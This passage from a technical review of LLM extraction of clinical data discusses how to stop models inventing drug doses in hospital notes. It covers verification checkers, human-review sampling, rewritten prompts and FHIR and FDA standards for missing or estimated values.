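VERGE better shows what a second check can do when the model has to judge each claim separately. Precision rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, and recall stayed at about 70%. The changes corrected 98 wrong answers but made 35 right ones wrong. Most of the improvement was for rectal pain and rectal bleeding, while errors rose slightly for diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss. One clinician supplied all the reference labels, so some apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

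A checker's usefulness also depends on how often the first model invents values. Suppose a checker rejects 95% of invented doses and 3% of real ones. If the first model has copied 600 stated doses and filled all 400 gaps with invented ones, the checker removes 380 invented doses and loses 18 real ones, which is worthwhile. If the first model has filled only four of the gaps, the checker removes about four invented doses and still loses 18 real ones. Most of its rejections would then be wrong, so the program should send the rejected values to a person or a second search instead of deleting them.

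A checker that has seen the typical-value list, or even just the extracted 10, might anchor on it. One way to avoid this is to give the second model only the note and the drug's name and ask what dose the note gives. The program then compares that answer with the extracted value. No clinical study seems to have compared this method with showing the model the extracted value, but the experiment would be simple.

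### Human review

People can handle unusual abbreviations, conflicting passages and clinical inferences that a fixed rule can't, but they are slow. The clinicians who labelled the VeriFact statements spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 judgements, about two and a half minutes each. At that rate, checking 1,000 doses would take a full working week. Checking a dose against a quote should be much quicker than searching a whole record, which is a good reason to require quotes. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a model that took 22 seconds to rate a whole summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians.

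Reviewers agree least about unsupported statements. Where at least one of the three VeriFact clinicians had chosen "not supported", agreement was 31% to 34%. When one of three people dissents, one pair in three still agrees, so these figures suggest that "not supported" was often the opinion of a single clinician. Doses should be easier to agree on than, for example, the reason staff intubated a patient, but having two reviewers and a rule for settling disagreements is still worthwhile.

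Nobody can review everything, so it matters which claims a person checks. VERGE sends a claim to a person when it can't settle the claim itself, which happened for 61 claims, or 1.5%. Based on the published precision and recall, about 300 of the final answers were wrong. Even if all 61 claims were among them, a reviewer who saw only those would miss about four-fifths of the errors.

Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the values that the program accepted, and another of the values it rejected. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) illustrates the limits of a small sample. A clinician checked ten facts that a model had extracted with quotes from medical consultations, and all ten quotes supported the facts. An extractor whose quotes support the facts only 90% of the time would pass that test about one time in three. The sample also happened to include no facts that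 the system's own audit had rejected, so it couldn't show whether the audit worked.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that language models extracted from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, used a more systematic review. Three doctors compared the extracted items with the source text one by one, after the developers had stopped changing the system. Judging single items separates a record with one wrong dose from a record that is wrong throughout. The developers calculated the sample size with a standard formula:

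*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected accuracy and *d* is the acceptable margin of error. If a hospital expects 95% of its extracted doses to be right and wants to measure this to within two percentage points, it needs to review about 460 of them.

### Why a match with the patient's table isn't enough

A match with the patient's prescription table doesn't show that a dose came from the note. In the example of 1,000 mentions, 200 of the 400 invented doses matched the table, so the simpler method of checking only the table would have accepted them.

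Repeated treatment makes chance matches even more likely. A patient in intensive care might have rows for 10, 20 and 40 mEq of potassium chloride on the same day, so any of these three common doses would match one of the rows.

A table can also make a correct extraction look wrong. In the EHR-INSPECTOR dataset from Kwon and colleagues, 27% of the entities conflict with the tables. A program that checked its extractions against the tables would reject these even if it had read the notes perfectly. Many of the conflicts may be trivial. In the earlier EHRCon dataset, about a third of all discrepancies were one-hour differences between the note and the table, possibly because of the record software. Other conflicts will be errors in the structured data, like the incorrect staff entries that *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports.

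Checking a value against a patient's other notes has a milder version of the same problem. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true and searches all of it. Suppose a nurse wrote "KCl 20 mEq" on Monday and "KCl repleted" on Tuesday, and a model added 20 mEq to the data from Tuesday's note. VeriFact might find support for that value in Monday's note. That's acceptable for a summary of the whole stay, but a row that cites Tuesday's note needs evidence from that note.

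The two comparisons work best in order, with the note first:

| | Table has the same dose | Table has a different dose |
|---|---|---|
| Note supports the extracted dose | Stated value, and the records agree | Stated value, and somebody should look into the conflict |
| Note gives no dose | Not documented in the note | Not documented in the note |

If the note gives no dose, the table does not affect the entry. A researcher who needs the dose can still take it from the table, as long as the dataset records the table as the source.

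## Prompts and records that keep typical values separate

A grounding check catches invented doses after a model has produced them, but a better prompt could prevent many of them. In the prompt by Kwon and colleagues, the instruction that most needs changing tells the model to attach each item's most frequent values.

### Rewriting the instruction

The first change is to replace the frequent values with a description of each item. The published list gives potassium chloride seven numbers and no unit. New entries might look like this:

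- Potassium chloride: drug. The dose is a number, in mEq, mmol or g.
- Temperature Fahrenheit: vital sign. A number, in °F.
- Skin Temperature: examination finding. One of: cold, cool, hot, warm.

These entries show the type of value, which is why Kwon and colleagues included typical values. A model can still work out that "T: 97" isn't a skin temperature, but the prompt no longer contains a potassium dose to copy. The categories have to stay because the model needs to know the options, but listing them all alphabetically, rather than the most frequent first, at least hides which one is typical. A program could write most of the descriptions from the hospital's tables by checking whether an item's values are numbers and reading the unit column.

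The second change is to stop calling the list an "answer key" and use it only to match names. The third is to take values only from the note and copy them as written, so that an unusual 15 mEq stays 15 and a program can convert grams later. The fourth is to say what to do when the note gives no value, because the published format allows empty brackets but has no rule for when to use them.

With these changes, the instruction could read:

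> Find every item in the note that matches an entry in the item list.
>
> 1. Use the item list only to decide which item a phrase refers to. It contains no information about this patient.
> 2. Copy the value and the unit exactly as the note gives them, and quote the words that contain them.
> 3. If the note names an item but gives no value, leave the value empty, set its status to "not documented" and quote the words that name the item. Treat a missing unit the same way.
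> 4. If the note says that a finding is absent, set the status to "absent" and quote the words.
> 5. If a value is partly illegible, or two passages conflict, copy what is there and set the status to "unclear".
> 6. Never enter a usual, normal or expected value.

The last change is to make the worked example agree with these rules:

> Item list: Drug A (dose is a number, in mg); Drug B (dose is a number, in mg).
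>
> Note: "Drug A given at noon. Drug B 13 mg given."
>
> Output: Drug A, dose empty, not documented, "Drug A given at noon". Drug B, dose 13 mg, stated, "Drug B 13 mg given".

The published example has no case like Drug A, where a dose is expected according to the list but missing from the note. The made-up names also reduce the risk of leakage, since Drug B won't appear in any real note.

The table applies both prompts to an invented note: "Potassium chloride given IV. Furosemide 15 mg IV. T 101. No rash."

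| Detail | Possible output under the original instruction | Output the new prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium chloride, dose | 10 | Empty, not documented |
| Furosemide, dose | 20 | 15 mg, stated |
| Temperature | 101 | 101, stated; unit not documented |
| Site of the temperature reading | Oral | No entry, because the note names no site |
| Rash | None | Absent |

Neither column comes from an actual run. The middle column shows a worst case, but a model might well follow the original's worked example instead. A program could later add °F to the temperature, because a patient's temperature can't be 101 °C, and label the unit as inferred.

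### If the typical values did help

Without the typical values, the model might miss some items. If a hospital's tables call an item "K repl", a few doses would help show that it is a drug and not a blood test. None of the published ablations isolates this benefit, but another experiment by Kwon and colleagues hints at where it might matter. They gave the tables and columns names that the model could not have seen before, and F1 under the lenient rules fell from 74.44 to 69.73. Familiarity with the MIMIC database therefore seems to help, and a hospital with its own naming habits may depend more on whatever else the prompt reveals about each item. (The experiment changed the names of tables and columns, though, which may matter less than the names of items.)

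A researcher could measure what the typical values contribute by running the first extraction pass on the same annotated notes with three versions of the list: names alone, names with descriptions, and names with typical values. For each version, the researcher would count how many annotated entities the model finds and links to the right item, and how many fields it fills when the note gives no value for them. The notes should include many items with obscure names, because the list is most likely to help with those.

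Suppose the typical values help the model find 12 more drugs per 1,000 mentions than the descriptions do, but also lead it to invent 40 more doses. The typical values would then be worse than the descriptions for building a dataset of doses, but might be better for a system that needs only the drug names.

Splitting the work into two calls could avoid the trade-off. The first prompt would include the typical values, and the model would return only item names and line numbers. The second would include the note, the matched items and their descriptions, but not the typical values, and the model would copy the values from the note. It couldn't copy a typical dose from the second prompt, although it could still supply one learned in training. The extra call would add to the cost.

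### What tests of similar prompts found

Nobody appears to have tested this particular rewrite, but three studies from 2026 tested parts of it.

Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B find heart and lung symptoms in notes and assign a diagnosis code to each. They compared four prompting methods, adding a filter to the last:

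| Method | Symptoms: precision | Symptoms: recall | Codes: precision | Codes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction only | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Plus a list of codes and definitions | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Plus an instruction not to assume anything | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Two separate steps, extraction then coding | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus a keyword filter | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

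The study used 593 notes, but this comparison covers only the 93 that Bai and colleagues used to develop the prompts, so the later methods had an advantage.

The list of definitions resembles an item list without typical values, and its use coincided with a large gain in precision. But the same prompt also introduced an instruction to leave out symptoms that the note denies, so the gain can't all be attributed to the definitions.

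The instruction not to assume anything raised precision by 6 points for symptoms and 11 for codes, but lowered recall for codes by 9 points. One note shows how both could happen. With the definitions alone, the model recorded a raised blood pressure reading, and a fast heartbeat because the patient's heart rate was 90, which is normal. With the stricter prompt, it left out both, but it also left out some extra heartbeats that the note did mention, on the grounds that no code on the list matched them directly. An instruction to copy only stated doses could similarly lower recall if it made a model omit doses written in an unusual format.

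Precision for symptoms rose most when Bai and colleagues split the task into two steps. This offers some support for separating matching from copying, although they also added a definition of symptoms and a rule about numerical findings at the same stage.

Their keyword filter deletes any entry containing a word such as "possible", "implied" or "involving". It improved precision, but it could also delete correct answers, because "involving" is part of the official name of one code, "Other symptoms and signs involving the circulatory and respiratory system". That may be one reason a second model, gpt-oss-120B, found only 61% of the codes in this category on the test notes.

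Bai and colleagues ran only the final method on the other 500 notes. With identical prompts, precision for symptoms, pooled across all the notes, was 0.63 for Llama and 0.89 for gpt-oss-120B, with recall of 0.86 and 0.87. Only 69 of these notes contained a heart or lung symptom, so the models had many more opportunities to invent one than during development. Llama did so in 26 notes and gpt-oss-120B in four. The most common errors came from assumptions, particularly labelling blood pressure as high or low from a reading alone.

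Murin's study of discharge summaries included an "evidence-first" prompt similar to the rewrite. For each field, the model first looks for relevant text in the note, then assigns a value based only on that text. If it finds nothing relevant to a clinical flag, it must answer "not documented" and not infer a probable answer from the patient's diagnosis or demographics.

The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether this prompt reduced invented answers. The evidence-first wording didn't keep answers stable when the model changed. When Murin kept the prompt the same and switched between the small and full-sized models, median kappa across the flags was 0.39 for the evidence-first prompt, 0.43 for the questionnaire and 0.32 for the prompt in ordinary prose. Merging "no" with "not documented" raised all three to about 0.7, which means much of the disagreement was again about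 how to answer when the note didn't mention something. A hospital that has tested a prompt on one model should test it again before switching to another.

Murin chose the prose prompt over the evidence-first one to process all 331,793 summaries. The prose prompt's output agreed best with a consensus of the three prompts, billing codes and text searches. But the calculation treated "not documented" as an abstention, so this agreement is weak evidence of which prompt best handled information missing from the summaries.

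The evidence-first prompt also requires at least one entry in the list of admission reasons, so a model that finds no reason in the note has to enter "other", the same answer it would give for a reason that fits none of the categories. Murin suggests using a separate field to record whether a note documents something, as the status in the rewritten prompt does.

Worked examples can also have drawbacks. In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, Karim and Uzuner (2026) extracted up to 193 kinds of observation from synthetic transcripts of nurses talking with patients. In their prompt, they listed each item's type and permitted categories, made units separate items, and told the model to omit anything the transcript didn't support. They then added examples from similar transcripts, including those patients' values.

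| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, full item list | 82.0% | 73.2% |
| The same, plus examples | 78.6% | 82.0% |
| The same, plus a second pass to check the output | 78.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, full item list | 72.9% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus examples | 77.2% | 68.2% |

The examples improved both precision and recall for Llama, but for GPT-5.2 they raised recall and lowered precision. Some of the extra errors may be values copied from the examples, though the study doesn't separate these from other mistakes. Instructing GPT-5.2 to remove unsupported items in the second pass made almost no difference, which suggests that telling a model to check its output can't replace checking it with a program.

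### A protocol that requires nulls

*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study at a London hospital, combines several of these safeguards but has no extraction results yet. Its prompt requires the model to return null for anything the text doesn't state, and "false" only where the text explicitly records absence. Every other answer must come with an exact quote.

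A program then searches the document for each quote and discards the value if the quote isn't there. In the protocol's example, an invented clinic letter never mentions COPD, a chronic lung disease, but the model returns "true" with the quote "long-standing COPD". The program doesn't find the quote, so it changes the answer to null and flags the case.

The team also plans to repeat the extraction for at least 300 patients, once with the same model and once with a different one. If kappa between the two runs of the same model is below 0.90 for any variable, they will check the prompt for ambiguity and revise it. Repetition can reveal unstable answers, but it would not reveal a usual dose that the model added every time, so two trained annotators will also review the records of at least 200 patients. The team will correct or exclude variables with an F1 below 0.80, or analyze their effect separately.

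Under the protocol, the repeat extraction uses the development set, which has only 50 patients. This detail needs fixing before the study starts.

A null in this design can also mean that the document didn't give the value, that the program couldn't find the quote, or that the extraction failed after repeated attempts. The program flags a missing quote, but a separate field for the reason would distinguish all three cases.

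Huang, Yi and colleagues don't plan to fill in missing values, although between 8% and 78% are missing, depending on the variable. Their prediction model multiplies each variable's contribution by 1 if the value is recorded and by 0 if it is missing, so this kind of analysis doesn't require estimates of missing values. If a patient has no recorded clinical values, the prediction is based on the MRI scan alone.

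### Storing an estimate beside the stated value

Some analyses do need an estimate, and the safest place for it is a field of its own. For the potassium chloride example with 600 stated doses, a record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Stated dose | (empty) |
| Status | Not documented |
| Evidence | "Potassium chloride given IV", line 1 |
| Estimated dose | 20 mEq (50%), 40 mEq (30%), 10 mEq (20%) |
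| Method | Frequency of stated doses; no other facts about this patient |
| Source population | 600 mentions with a stated dose, same hospital |
| Provenance of the stated fields | Note, model version, prompt version and date of extraction |
| Provenance of the estimate | Program version and date of calculation |

The estimate lists three doses with their probabilities because a single value of 20 would hide the uncertainty. If the analyst uses multiple imputation instead, it is simpler to keep the completed datasets in separate files and link them to the original rows.

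Keeping stated and estimated doses in separate columns makes an incomplete export much easier to notice, because a file without the estimates has gaps. A common alternative is to put all the doses in one column and mark the estimates in another, but if someone exports the doses without the marks, every estimate looks like a stated value. Software that displays records to clinicians should show only the stated dose unless someone asks for the estimate.

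Separate columns also prevent estimates from feeding back into the system. A program can count only the stated values when it updates the item descriptions or any typical-value list the hospital still keeps.

### Standards for missing and estimated values

Hospitals don't have to invent all of these fields. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* includes an extension that attaches a reason to the element whose value is missing, so a drug record can stay in place with a code explaining why it has no dose. Systems such as the one by Brens and colleagues, which requires a dosage instruction for every drug, could use that code instead of making up an amount, provided their validity checks accept it.

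The permitted reasons are in HL7's *CodeSystem* (2019). None of them means "the note doesn't mention it", so an extraction program has to choose the nearest:

| Situation | Nearest code | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The patient received the drug, but the note gives no dose | unknown | The value should exist |
| A pharmacist is looking up the dose | temp-unknown | The value may become known |
| The extraction failed | error | A system problem caused the gap |
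| The note has a smudged "1? mEq" | as-text | The text holds information that doesn't fit the field |
| The note doesn't mention cholesterol | No good match | The test may or may not have taken place |

For cholesterol, "not-performed" would be a claim about what the hospital did, and "unknown" would imply that a result should exist. It is better to create no cholesterol result and record in the extraction dataset that the note doesn't mention one. A local status of "not documented" is worth keeping even for the potassium dose, because "unknown" doesn't show that the program looked only at the note.

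Other standards cover where a value came from. FHIR's Provenance resource links a piece of data to the people, software and sources behind it. OMOP, a common layout for research databases, has fields for the type of source behind each row, such as a prescription or an insurance claim. These fields describe the whole row, so they can't show that the drug came from a note but the dose from a calculation. CDISC, which sets standards for clinical trial data, comes closer with flags for imputed dates, which are dates an analyst has completed, for example when a patient remembered the month but not the day.

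### Official guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published advice on using data from health records. FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024) is final guidance on health records and insurance claims as evidence for decisions about drugs and biological products. According to the trade summary *Real-World Data: FDA's final Guidance on the Use of eHRs in Clinical Studies*, a study protocol that uses AI to extract data should specify:

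- the assumptions and parameters of the algorithm
- the source of the data used to build it
- whether experts supervised it
- the metrics used to validate the method

A typical-value list seems to fall under the first two points, so a company following this advice would have to disclose the list and the population it is based on. An obvious metric for the last point would be how often the model fabricates values for fields the note doesn't mention.

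A separate FDA document on medical devices, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), is explicitly non-binding. Like FDA guidance in general, it consists of recommendations, and a company may take another approach if it meets the binding laws and regulations. Both documents concern evidence for FDA decisions, so they don't directly address a hospital that extracts doses for its own use.
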